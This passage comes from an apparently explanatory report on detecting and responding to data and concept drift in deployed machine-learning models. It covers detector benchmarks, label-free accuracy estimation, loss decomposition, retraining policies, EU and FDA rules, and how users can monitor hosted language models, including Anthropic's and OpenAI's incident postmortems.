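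In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, introduced a change at a random point and repeated this 50 times. ABCD(X), which monitors only the inputs, ranked first on every dataset when they abruptly rearranged the features. When they relabelled one class as another without changing the inputs, its average rank was 13.1 out of 14. The best detector in that test, SEED, monitored the model's errors and had an average rank of 1.1.

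ABCD(X) also failed on drift that an input monitor could in principle detect. Its average rank was 12.7 when Cerqueira and colleagues removed cases with high values of one feature, which changes P(X). In real use, seasonal patterns would probably cause input monitors to raise more alarms about harmless changes, but shuffling removed those patterns.

Some label-free methods are described as concept-drift detectors. Pham and colleagues point out that many of these only monitor P(X) and assume that P(Y|X) changes at the same time. This assumption is often reasonable. The pandemic, for example, changed both who was in hospital and what a fever was likely to indicate. But a new payment rule or a change in a reader's taste can change P(Y|X) without changing P(X), and these methods would then miss the drift.

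### The same inputs, two different accuracies

Even when the inputs change, they do not determine the model's new accuracy. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove that perfect knowledge of the old P(X,Y) and the new P(X) is enough to calculate an arbitrary classifier's accuracy only if further assumptions uniquely determine the new P(Y|X). Because knowing the new P(Y|X) would also be enough to construct the best possible model for the new data, estimating accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as finding that model. It follows that no single estimation method works for every kind of drift.

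Suppose a model diagnoses pneumonia whenever an X-ray shows a shadow. At first, 10% of patients have pneumonia. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it, so 18% of all X-rays show one and the model is 90% accurate. Later, 34% of X-rays show a shadow.

There are two simple explanations. Under label shift, pneumonia has become more common and now affects 30% of patients. Shadows are as common as before among patients with pneumonia and among those without it, and the model is still 90% accurate. Under covariate shift, more patients have shadows, but the chance of pneumonia given a shadow is still 50%. The model's accuracy is then about 82%. The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both cases, so any method that estimates accuracy correctly under one explanation gets it wrong under the other. A doctor might know which explanation is more plausible,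 but only from information outside the data.

### How label-free estimates of accuracy work

*Importance weighting* assumes covariate shift. It gives each old labelled case a weight of P_new(x)/P_old(x), so that cases of a kind that has become twice as common count double. The model's weighted accuracy on the old cases is the estimate of its accuracy on the new ones. The method cannot handle kinds of case that never occurred in the old data, and a data fault can make its estimate badly wrong. After the switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit described earlier, it would match freezing days with old hot ones. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* notes that most research on estimating performance makes strong assumptions of this kind about where a change comes from. The paper studies what happens when population changes and data faults occur together.

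*Confidence-based estimation* uses the model's own probabilities to estimate its performance without knowing the correct answers. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, giving each an 80% chance of disease, and leaves 900 unflagged at 5% each. If the probabilities are right, about 80 of the alerts are correct, 20 are false, and the model misses 45 cases. Its estimated accuracy is therefore 93.5%, its *precision* (the share of alerts that are correct) is 80%, and its *recall* (the share of real cases that it flags) is 64%.

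These estimates depend on the model's calibration. If a new treatment cuts the true rate of disease among flagged patients from 80% to 40%, precision also falls to 40%, but the estimate stays at 80%. The score for suicide attempts described earlier would have caused a similar error in 2017, when it predicted too many attempts.

Data drift can break calibration even if P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a model predicts an 80% probability of disease for two equally common kinds of patient, and 90% of the first kind and 70% of the second have the disease. The model is well calibrated on average. If the second kind becomes much more common, the model becomes overconfident, even though the risk for each kind has not changed.

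Neural networks also tend to be overconfident from the start, so estimators first adjust their probabilities using old labelled data. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) argue that a single adjustment for all classes works badly when one class is rare, because models are typically overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts each class separately and combines several measures of confidence. They tested it in 6,572 settings across six tasks and report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification. They concentrate on changes in how images are taken, such as a different scanner, which favour the method because they do not change what disease the patient has.

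*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, does not treat confidence as a probability. It works in two steps:

1. On old labelled data, find the confidence threshold for which the share of cases below it equals the model's error rate.
2. On new data, use the share of cases below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

If the model had a 10% error rate on the old cases and 10% of the old cases had a confidence below 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 25% of the new cases fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy is 75%. The method assumes that the same threshold fits the new data. If the model becomes confidently wrong, the estimate will be too high.

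*Disagreement-based estimation* requires a second copy of the model, trained on the same data but with different random choices. The share of new cases on which the copies disagree is the estimated error rate. This can work well if the two copies make different mistakes. When both give the same wrong answer, the method counts the case as correct.

Garg and colleagues compared these estimators on many datasets. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for some of them.

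| New data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, natural differences | 6.5 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures with artificial corruption | 10.2 | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Digits from other collections | 16.0 | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Unfamiliar subtypes of living things | 27.0 | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
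| Unfamiliar subtypes of objects | 31.5 | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, though its inventors ran the comparison. Disagreement estimated accuracy reasonably well on corrupted pictures but failed on the Amazon reviews. One plausible reason is that both copies started from the same pretrained language model and so shared many of its mistakes. Every method did badly on unfamiliar subtypes, such as when a model trained on some breeds of dog has to recognise others. An operator who relied on ATC could believe that accuracy was 80% when it was 62%.

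An estimator can also learn from past shifts, but then its accuracy depends on the next shift resembling them. Garg and colleagues used labelled data from familiar subtypes to correct an estimator based on the drop in average confidence. On unfamiliar living things, the correction reduced the estimator's average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, which was still worse than uncorrected ATC.

In nearly all of these tests, a person would give each picture or review the same label before and after the shift. The tests therefore show how well the estimators work on unfamiliar inputs, but provide almost no evidence about concept drift.

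### Testing for harm directly

Some recent methods are designed to raise an alarm only when a shift is harmful. Badea and colleagues describe one by Amoukou and colleagues, which trains a second model to predict where the first will make large errors. Old labelled data determine how high a predicted error must be before a case counts as suspect, and the monitor tracks the share of suspect cases with a sequential test like those described earlier. The monitor ignores many harmless changes, but its false-alarm guarantee does not compensate for an outdated error predictor. If P(Y|X) changes and the inputs do not, the share of suspect cases will stay the same.

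The error predictor also has to be accurate to begin with. Badea and colleagues built a simplified version for their X-ray models, and it explained only 6% and 8% of the variation in errors between images. As they note, this is not a fair test of the original method, but it suggests that a model's mistakes can be hard to predict even before any drift.

Badea and colleagues also tested whether simpler signals could predict how much harm an unfamiliar kind of image alteration would do. They fitted each signal to nine kinds of alteration on one model, then predicted the effect of the tenth on the other model. The shift in the average predicted probability best predicted the rise in squared error. Its predictions were off by 0.0068 on average, compared with 0.0148 for a baseline that always predicted the average harm from the other nine.

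For the loss of AUC, however, the same signal was 63% less accurate than the baseline, and an MMD test on the internal numbers did best. This makes sense because AUC measures ranking, which can stay the same when the average prediction shifts. Operators therefore have to decide which kind of harm matters before choosing a signal. Some of the alterations improved calibration, so a change in outputs is not always bad.

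### The case for early warning

A drift test can be useful even if most of the changes it flags do no harm. Kore and colleagues recommend drift tests mainly for situations where labels are slow or expensive to obtain. A hospital can then use an alarm to decide when to pay experts to measure performance again.

Whether this saves money depends on how often the alarms are right. Suppose harmful drift occurs in one month out of 12, and a test raises an alarm in 80% of harmful months and 20% of the others. The hospital will get about three alarms a year, and roughly one in four will be correct. If it pays for 200 expert labels after each alarm, it will buy about 600 a year instead of the 2,400 needed for a check every month, but it will miss one harmful month in five. The savings may justify that risk for a tool that sorts routine scans, but not for one that decides who gets urgent treatment.

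The old-versus-new classifier can further reduce the number of labels needed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the cases it most confidently identifies as new and checking the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this correctly distinguished harmful shifts from harmless ones and needed 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than labelling the full sample. But these cases are the most unusual, so the model's accuracy on them doesn't measure its overall accuracy.

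Data drift tests are useful even to teams that have labels. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, a hospital checks a model each month on 90 men and 10 women, which matches its patient population. The model makes errors on 7 of the men and 2 of the women, so its measured error rate is 9%. If the population changes to 90% women and the hospital keeps testing on 90 men and 10 women, it will still measure 9%, but the true rate will be about 19%. A count of current patients by sex would reveal the problem without labels.

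The lender is in a harder position than the hospital because no expert can look at a new loan and say whether the borrower will default. An alarm in March about unusual applications may be the lender's only warning before defaults begin months later. If the economy worsens but the applications look the same as last year's, the lender will not get that warning.

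## What should follow a drift alarm?

A drift alarm is evidence of a change, but the right response depends on the cause, and many alarms do not require repairing the model. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) examined 590,000 transactions in which 190 of 428 features had clearly shifted, yet a fraud model's performance did not consistently fall. If an alarm comes from a test on inputs or outputs, the operator should therefore label a random sample of recent cases to check whether performance has fallen.

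If performance has fallen, a sensible order is to look for broken data, then check whether the fall affects only some groups, and then estimate how much of it comes from changed inputs and how much from a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. The early checks take little effort, and an undetected data fault would make the later ones misleading.

### Broken data

Staff can start by comparing recent records with the baseline on simple measures, such as the number of records, the share of missing values, the range of each feature and the time each record takes to arrive. They should also trace a few cases back to the original source. A temperature of 30 is plausible in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, so a range check alone would miss the switch described earlier. Staff should check the labels too, because a new coding rule can make an unchanged model score worse. A release log will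 show whether performance began to fall when the team itself changed something.

Retraining on a broken data feed can make matters worse. If a supplier mistakenly starts sending temperatures in Fahrenheit and the team retrains on them, the new model will work until the supplier corrects the mistake, and will then fail.

Rauba and colleagues criticise what they call "reason-agnostic" methods, which respond to every fall in performance the same way, usually by retraining. They propose a system that lists possible causes with a probability for each, chooses repairs to match, and tests them before applying one. In their made-up example, a diabetes model gets worse, and the system puts the chance of faulty data at 95%, concept drift at 3% and overfitting at 2%. It tries two repairs. One removes impossible values, such as ages over 200, and retrains the model, while the other adds feature interaction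 terms. The system keeps the first because it gives a lower loss on new data.

Their software uses a language model to suggest causes and repairs. For most operators, the testing step is probably the most useful part, since it limits the damage from a wrong diagnosis. But the test depends on sound labels, and it may favour the wrong repair if a sensor fault has corrupted most of them.

### Which cases are affected?

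In the earlier two-group example, accuracy on group B fell from 70% to 60%, but this lowered overall accuracy by only two points. A team that looked only at the average might ignore the problem or retrain a model that still works well for most cases. The team should measure performance separately for each group that matters, but small groups give noisy results. With 100 new labelled cases from group B, the standard error is about five points, so even a ten-point fall is only just distinguishable from chance. Checking many groups also produces more false alarms, so the team can search for affected groups in half of the data and confirm them in the other half.

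*Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection* (Cabrera Martin, Trovati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate part of this check. The method sorts cases into clusters with similar inputs and runs a separate ADWIN detector on the errors in each. In simulations on five datasets, it used up to 75% fewer cases for retraining than methods that adapt continuously, and its performance stayed competitive. Retraining on a sliding window of recent data often gave the best predictions but required far more resources.

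The simulations favour the method somewhat, because Cabrera Martin and colleagues created the drift by altering clusters of cases. After an alarm in one cluster, the system also retrains the whole model on the two latest batches, while the version with a single detector uses only one batch, so some of the benefit may come from the extra data.

### Dividing the loss between inputs and relationship

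Cai and colleagues divide a change in loss into three parts. As before, p and q are the old and new input distributions, s is the distribution they share, and R₀(x) and R₁(x) are the average losses on input x in the old and new periods:

L₁ − L₀ = Σ_x [s(x) − p(x)] R₀(x) + Σ_x s(x) [R₁(x) − R₀(x)] + Σ_x [q(x) − s(x)] R₁(x)

The outer sums measure the effect of changed inputs, and the middle sum measures the effect of a changed relationship on inputs that are common in both periods.

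In the two-group example, the mix moves from 80/20 to 50/50 and accuracy on group A falls from 95% to 85%. The shared mix is about 68% group A and 32% group B. Moving from the old mix to the shared mix lowers overall accuracy from 90% to 87.07%. Changing the relationship between inputs and outcomes then lowers it to 80.24%, and moving to the new mix lowers it to 77.5%. The table matches each part of this loss with a possible repair and with a test that Cai and colleagues ran on a model that predicts employment.

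| Source of loss | Loss in the example | Possible repair | Test on census data | Accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar but difficult cases are more common | 2.93 points | Give such cases more weight in the old data | Training data with too many people aged 25 or under | 69%, then 80% |
| The relationship has changed | 6.83 points | Add a missing feature or collect new labels | A West Virginia model without education levels, used in Maryland | 61%, then 70% |
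| Rare or new cases are more common | 2.74 points | Collect labels for those cases | Training data with nobody over 25 | 66%, then 73% |

These are large improvements, but Cai and colleagues constructed the shifts, so they knew the causes. In the Maryland test, the decomposition correctly attributed much of the loss to a changed relationship. It could not identify education as the missing feature, and a real team would have to infer that from its knowledge of the two states.

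A test on satellite images shows how a repair for the wrong problem can fail. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a neural network to represent old and new images in ways that are hard to tell apart. The method reduced the loss from changed inputs, as intended, but increased the loss from a changed relationship between those representations and the correct answers. Overall, the network did no better on the new images than one trained in the ordinary way.

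The decomposition needs labels from both periods and enough *overlap*, meaning kinds of case that occur in both. Without overlap, the two relationships can't be compared. In the test with nobody over 25 in the training data, the method therefore attributes the poor performance on older people to changed inputs, even if the relationship is different for them too. Cai and colleagues also warn that the division between the two input terms can be somewhat arbitrary, so a small difference between them should not decide which repair to use.

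### Sharing the loss among several causes

The split depends on which change the calculation makes first. In the earlier two-group example, it is either 7.5 points for the inputs and 5 for the relationship, or 4.5 and 8. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) averages over all possible orders, which gives 6 points for the inputs and 6.5 for the relationship. These averages are *Shapley values*, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among the players who produced it.

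The same approach works for more than two causes. The team first draws a *causal graph*, a diagram of which variables directly affect which others. Each variable then has its own distribution given its direct causes, and any of these distributions may have changed. The share of the loss due to a change d is

share of d = average over all orders of [loss after the earlier changes and d − loss after the earlier changes alone]

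The method estimates the loss for a combination of changes by reweighting old cases to resemble data in which only those changes have occurred. Ten possible changes have 1,024 combinations, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations when there are many possible changes.

They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained at hospitals in the Midwestern US and applied in the South. They had removed some older patients from the training data, which gave them one known cause to look for. They used only 250 patients from the South. The Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, rose by 0.0366. The method attributed 0.0108 of this rise, or 29.5%, to age.

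Adding more older patients from the Midwest to the training data then improved performance in the South by 10.8%. This worked better than retraining on the 250 Southern patients alone or on both regions' data together. The result is encouraging, although the researchers had chosen one of the causes themselves.

The method requires stronger assumptions than Cai and colleagues' decomposition does. The team must know the causal graph and observe every variable in it, the distributions must change independently of one another, and every kind of case in the new data must also be possible in the old data. The team needs the graph because the data alone may fit more than one explanation.

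A wrong graph can make the method report effects that didn't occur, as the earlier pneumonia example shows. Pneumonia causes shadows on X-rays, and when it becomes more common, the model's accuracy stays at 90%. With the correct graph, the method finds one change, which has no effect on accuracy. If the team draws the arrow from shadows to pneumonia, the method reports that changed inputs lowered accuracy by about five points and that a changed relationship between shadows and pneumonia raised it by the same amount.

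Most teams probably do not have a causal graph they can trust in this much detail, so it is better for them to start with the simpler distinction between a change in the inputs and a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

### Matching the repair to the cause

If the data feed is broken, the team should fix it and rerun the affected cases. If familiar cases have become more or less common, the team can reweight the old training data to match the new mix. Reweighting mainly helps when improving the model's predictions for one group makes them worse for another. It won't help a model that already predicts as well as possible for every kind of case, even if hard cases have become more common.

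*Recalibration* suits a model that still ranks cases well but gives the wrong probabilities. It leaves the model alone and adjusts its output p with a formula such as

new log-odds = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

In the earlier example of a treatment that halves every patient's odds of a heart attack, the right values are a = −0.69 and b = 1. With b fixed at 1, the team only has to estimate a. If it has labels for 500 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the standard error of a is about 0.14, which is small enough for the estimate to be useful. Only about 55 of those patients (11%) would have heart attacks, so a complex model trained on the 500 patients alone could easily be worse than the old one.

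Recalibration also works for label shift. When pneumonia rises from 10% to 30% of patients, multiplying the odds by 3.86 corrects the predicted chance of pneumonia from 50% to 79% for someone with a shadow. But one formula cannot correct a model whose predictions have become too high for one group and too low for another.

When the relationship has changed in a way that alters the ranking, the usual repair is to retrain on recent labels, sometimes with new features. If the drop in performance began with one of the team's own releases, rolling back to the previous version is quicker, provided the team has kept the old preprocessing code and settings as well as the weights. Rolling back will not help with a change in the world unless earlier conditions have returned.

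When no repair is available soon enough, the operator should withdraw the model, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alert. Withdrawal also means that staff lose any correct warnings the model still gives. The operator should therefore compare the model's current performance with the care patients would receive without it, because a model that has become much worse since launch can still be better than having no model.

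### When retraining fails or does harm

A shortage of recent labels is probably the most common problem. In one of Dasari's experiments with loan data, a model that updated itself after every case was 71.5% accurate without any full retraining and 70.2% accurate with scheduled retraining. Dasari attributes the drop to the small recent sample used in each full retraining, which made the model briefly lose older knowledge. The difference is small, but retraining used extra resources and brought no benefit.

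Retraining can also come too late when patterns recur. A shop that retrains in early January on December's purchases will have a model of holiday spending just as the holidays end. It could instead keep a separate model for each season, or add the date as a feature so that one model can learn both holiday and ordinary spending.

Retraining on data that the model has helped to shape is also risky. In the earlier example, it would lead a hospital to stop giving effective treatment.

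A team should compare the old and new models on the same recent labelled cases, kept out of training. Suppose that, of 400 such cases, only the new model is right on 26 and only the old model is right on 14. The new model is then three percentage points more accurate, but the difference is not quite significant at the 5% level, so the team might reasonably wait for more labels. It should also compare the models within important groups, since the new model can be more accurate overall but less accurate for one of them.

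### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Many organisations retrain at fixed intervals, while others wait for an alarm. Dasari compared these policies in 3,933 simulated runs with a simple linear model. Each run allowed only 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model came into use after a delay. The table gives average accuracy on artificial data after drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrainings.

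| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When the recent error rate passes a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When ADWIN detects a change in errors | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule clearly performed best under abrupt and gradual drift. It did worse than both kinds of alarm under recurring drift, where the pattern switched every 1,000 cases. However, the 4.1-point difference between the schedule and the error threshold was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

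The alarms failed for different reasons. When new models came into use quickly, the threshold policy used all its retrainings, an average of 11.7 per run, before any drift had occurred. ADWIN often missed gradual drift and left most of its allowed retrainings unused.

The threshold may have been too low for this test. Dasari set it at a 27% error rate, just above a normal rate of 23.8%. That normal rate is close to the error rate of models that learned continuously, so a fixed model would probably exceed the threshold often, even without drift. When new models took longer to deploy, the system could not retrain as often, and the threshold policy's accuracy under abrupt drift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as the schedule's. A minimum wait between retrainings might therefore remove much of the schedule's advantage.

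Delay can also disrupt a retraining schedule. In one setting, the system was due to retrain every 500 cases, but each new model took 520 cases to come into use. The system did not start one retraining while another was under way, so it skipped every other scheduled retraining.

The choice of policy mattered far less for models that updated after every labelled case. On the artificial data, their accuracy was between 77.1% and 77.4% with every policy, including no retraining. This strongly favours continuous updates where labels arrive immediately and are reliable. Continuous updates are of little use to a lender that waits a year for labels, and they would let a corrupted label affect the model immediately. The result may differ for large neural networks, which Dasari did not test.

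Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, got a result more favourable to alarms. They measured the combined cost of errors and retraining instead of accuracy alone:

total cost = α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose a company makes 10,000 predictions a month, each error costs $5 and retraining costs $10,000. Then α is 0.2. If a new model lowers the error rate by five percentage points, it saves $2,500 a month and takes four months to pay for itself. If drift will make it obsolete in three months, the company should keep the old model.

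Across a range of α values, retraining after an ADWIN alarm cost less than a periodic schedule on six of seven datasets, but by at most about 6%. On the seventh, which records flight delays, it cost about 10% more. Retraining after alarms from two other detectors at the same significance level cost more than the schedule on five of the seven datasets. Regol and colleagues used ADWIN to monitor labels rather than the model's errors, so their test also differs from Dasari's in what triggered the alarm.

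Their method forecasts how the current model and possible new ones will perform, then retrains if doing so is likely to reduce the total cost. It had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. On the electricity price dataset, when retraining was expensive, the best choice in hindsight was never to retrain. The forecasting method retrained 0.1 times per run on average, compared with once for ADWIN, which could not account for the cost.

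Neither study supports a universal rule. Retraining on a schedule is a reasonable default when the team can afford it and has no well-tested detector. Alarms are more attractive when retraining is expensive or drift is rare, but they need a sensible threshold and a limit on how often they can trigger retraining. A schedule with extra retraining after serious alarms might combine the advantages of both, but Dasari leaves that for future work.

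The choice between retraining on a schedule and retraining after an alarm may depend mainly on the labelling work involved. Pham and colleagues note that periodic retraining and alarms from detectors that need every label both require a lot of expert work. The Ericsson experts also wanted to label at convenient times, which is easier with a schedule than with sudden alarms.

### Monitoring in practice

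Many organisations have not decided what to do when an alarm goes off. At the NIST workshops that Rao and colleagues drew on, one participant said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Another asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Participants also disagreed or were unsure about how often to monitor, and whether to retest a system on a fixed schedule or after particular events.

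Rao and colleagues distinguish barriers, which are known obstacles to good monitoring, from gaps, which have received too little attention. The barriers include a lack of high-quality labels, detecting drift, and tracking systems over long periods. Setting baselines and thresholds is a gap. It is a serious one for people who have to respond to alarms, because without an agreed baseline they have no clear point at which a fall in performance requires action.

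More than 200 people attended the workshops, and the papers under review raised many of the same problems. The organisers invited specialists to two of the workshops, and the document concentrates on generative AI, so it is better evidence of what practitioners worry about than of how common each problem is. It offers little guidance on what to do. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, describes the document's main contribution as identifying and organising the challenges.

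Before deployment, a team can write down how large a fall in performance requires a review, who will investigate, who has the authority to switch the model off, and what staff will use in its place. These decisions are harder to make well during an incident, especially if the people who built the model have moved to other work.

### What the rules require

In the EU, Article 72 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to have a written plan for monitoring them after release, and to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Organisations that use these systems will also have to monitor them according to the provider's instructions. Article 72 does not prescribe a particular drift test, alarm threshold or retraining schedule.

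The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

The US FDA published final guidance in December 2024 on *predetermined change control plans* for medical devices that use AI. In these plans, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can retrain the model within the plan's limits without a new application for each change. In September 2025, the agency asked the public how manufacturers and hospitals measure the performance of AI devices in use and how they detect and respond to drift. The request did not itself require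 anyone to monitor their devices.

These rules affect which repairs are available after an alarm. A hospital can usually stop using a device at once, but a manufacturer may need the FDA's permission before retraining the device in a way its plan does not cover.

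## How can users tell whether a hosted language model, or the judge scoring it, has changed?

A company that builds on a hosted language model sees only its own requests and the model's answers. It can save some requests and send them again later, and a large enough shift in the answers shows that the service has changed. Such checks can cost less than a dollar a year per model. Telling whether the model got worse takes more work, especially when another hosted model scores the answers, because that model can change too.

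### What a provider can change

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these changes by layer. At the model layer, a provider can train the weights further, substitute a smaller model that imitates the original, or apply *quantisation*, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and computation. At the system layer, the provider can change the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede each conversation), the safety filters, the tools available to the model, the computation allowed per answer, or where each request is routed. At the surface layer, the provider's chatbot can behave differently from its API, the interface that customers' software uses, even under the same model name. Providers can also change the chips and software that run the model.

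Using the same model name gives users only limited protection against changes. Some names are *aliases*, which the provider can point at a new version at any time. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A *snapshot* name is supposed to refer to one fixed version, so the weights should stay the same, but the provider can still change the system around them.

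Abraham and Bucknall scored the public documentation of nine model providers. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only two published a central list of which snapshot each alias pointed to. Eight kept a public changelog, mostly for launches and prices, and at most four providers documented changes in the behaviour of existing versions. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the provider's published safety evaluation. Six providers' terms of service restricted benchmarking or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent tests.

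One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The results show that customers usually can't rely on the documentation to learn about changes. They don't show how often undisclosed changes happen, because the scoring measured only what providers disclose.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

People still cite Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of ChatGPT's models, described earlier, as evidence that hosted models get worse, though it is now mainly of historical interest. *Test Before You Deploy* repeats the comparison's best-known result, that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10%, and says the drop happened without a version change. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the two versions were explicitly different.

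The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected at the time that changed behaviour is not the same as lost capability. The June version of GPT-4 had started to put formatting marks around its code. The test ran the whole answer as a program, so the answer failed even if the code inside the marks was correct. A fair test of programming ability would have removed the marks first. The change was still a problem for customers whose software ran the answers unedited, but they could have fixed it with a line of code to strip out the marks.

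### Three bugs at Anthropic

The best-documented decline of a hosted model took place in August and September 2025, when three infrastructure bugs affected Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes them in detail:

- From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first. A routine change in load balancing on 29 August sent many more requests to these servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%.
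- From 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to words or characters that should have been very unlikely. Some users who asked questions in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.
- Also in late August, new code for choosing the next word exposed a fault in a compiler, which sometimes made the system discard the most probable choice. An older workaround had hidden the fault, and engineers removed it because they thought they had fixed the cause.

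About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some were affected much more than others because the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Misrouted requests peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. Each bug also caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

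A bug that affects only a small share of requests is hard to detect with an ordinary evaluation. Suppose a model gets 80% of test questions right when they are routed correctly and 60% when they are misrouted. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the 5% significance level, the provider would need about a million test questions before the change and another million after it. If 16% of requests were misrouted, about 2,500 before and 2,500 after would be enough. The test questions must also pass through the same routing as customers' requests, or the evaluation will miss the bug entirely. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

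### Claude Code and Codex

In early 2026, Claude Code users began complaining again. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | In effect | What Anthropic's tests found |
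|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Slightly lower intelligence on most tasks, with much shorter waits |
| Once a session had been idle for over an hour, a bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn | 26 March to 10 April | Nothing at first, because the bug needed an idle session and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce |
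| New system prompt told the model to write less | 16 to 20 April | Nothing in several weeks of tests before release, then a 3% drop on one test in a broader set |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off, which Anthropic explained in a message inside the product. The second was a programming error that got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Anthropic has not published the share of traffic that any of the changes affected. It says only that each one affected a different group of users at a different time, so their combined effect looked like a broad and inconsistent decline.

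Anthropic's API was unaffected, so a customer who regularly sent it saved prompts would have correctly found no change. To notice the second problem, someone would have had to test Claude Code itself by continuing a task in a session left idle for more than an hour. A monitor can detect changes only in the part of the service it tests, and only under the conditions it tests.

OpenAI received a similar wave of complaints about Codex, its programming agent, in autumn 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), the Codex team's report on its investigation, describes several smaller problems but no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so the team removed it. A bug that made answers switch language in mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that performance fell each time the system summarised a long conversation to make room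 for more, and that a growing share of sessions used this feature.

Users were also connecting more external tools to Codex, so part of the apparent decline may have come from changes in how people used it. Across all users this would be data drift, although to each user it would look as if the model had got worse. Replaying old requests, as described earlier, can help distinguish a change in usage from a change in the model.

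Anthropic and OpenAI were unusually open about their own mistakes in their reports, which makes the reports more believable, but outsiders cannot check the traffic figures or rule out other causes. Early notices usually contain much less information. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), an incident opened on 27 October 2026, initially said only that the company was investigating a potential issue.

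### Replaying a fixed set of tasks

The simplest outside check is to give the model the same tasks at regular intervals and score the answers. *Test Before You Deploy* recommends grouping the tasks by what could go wrong in the customer's product and setting a separate standard for each group. A company that uses a model to write database software might require 95% of the code to pass its tests, every structured output to have the correct format, and no output to contain a security flaw. If a new version misses any of these standards, the company reviews it before adopting it. This works best when the customer can choose when to switch, because if the provider changes the model behind the same name, the customer can only respond afterwards.

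Strict standards need some allowance for chance. Suppose a model gets the format right 99% of the time and the company tests it on 20 prompts. It will make at least one mistake in about 18% of test runs, so a rule that requires a perfect score will often block a model that hasn't changed.

The paper's own trial shows the opposite risk of reading too much into a few answers. The researchers gave 25 prompts to several Claude models, three to five times each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They took this as a hint of a silent infrastructure change, but ordinary variation between answers could easily explain it. They would have needed many repetitions on both days to distinguish the two.

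Repeated testing costs money. Chauvin and colleagues describe DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A company can afford that for one important model, but it would be expensive for a researcher who wants to monitor hundreds of models.

### Comparing samples of answers

It takes less work to test only whether the distribution of answers has changed, without checking whether they are right. The maximum mean discrepancy test described earlier can do this for text, given a measure of how similar two answers are. Gao, Liang and Guestrin measure similarity by counting the positions at which two answers differ. The comparison needs no answer key, so the prompts can be about anything.

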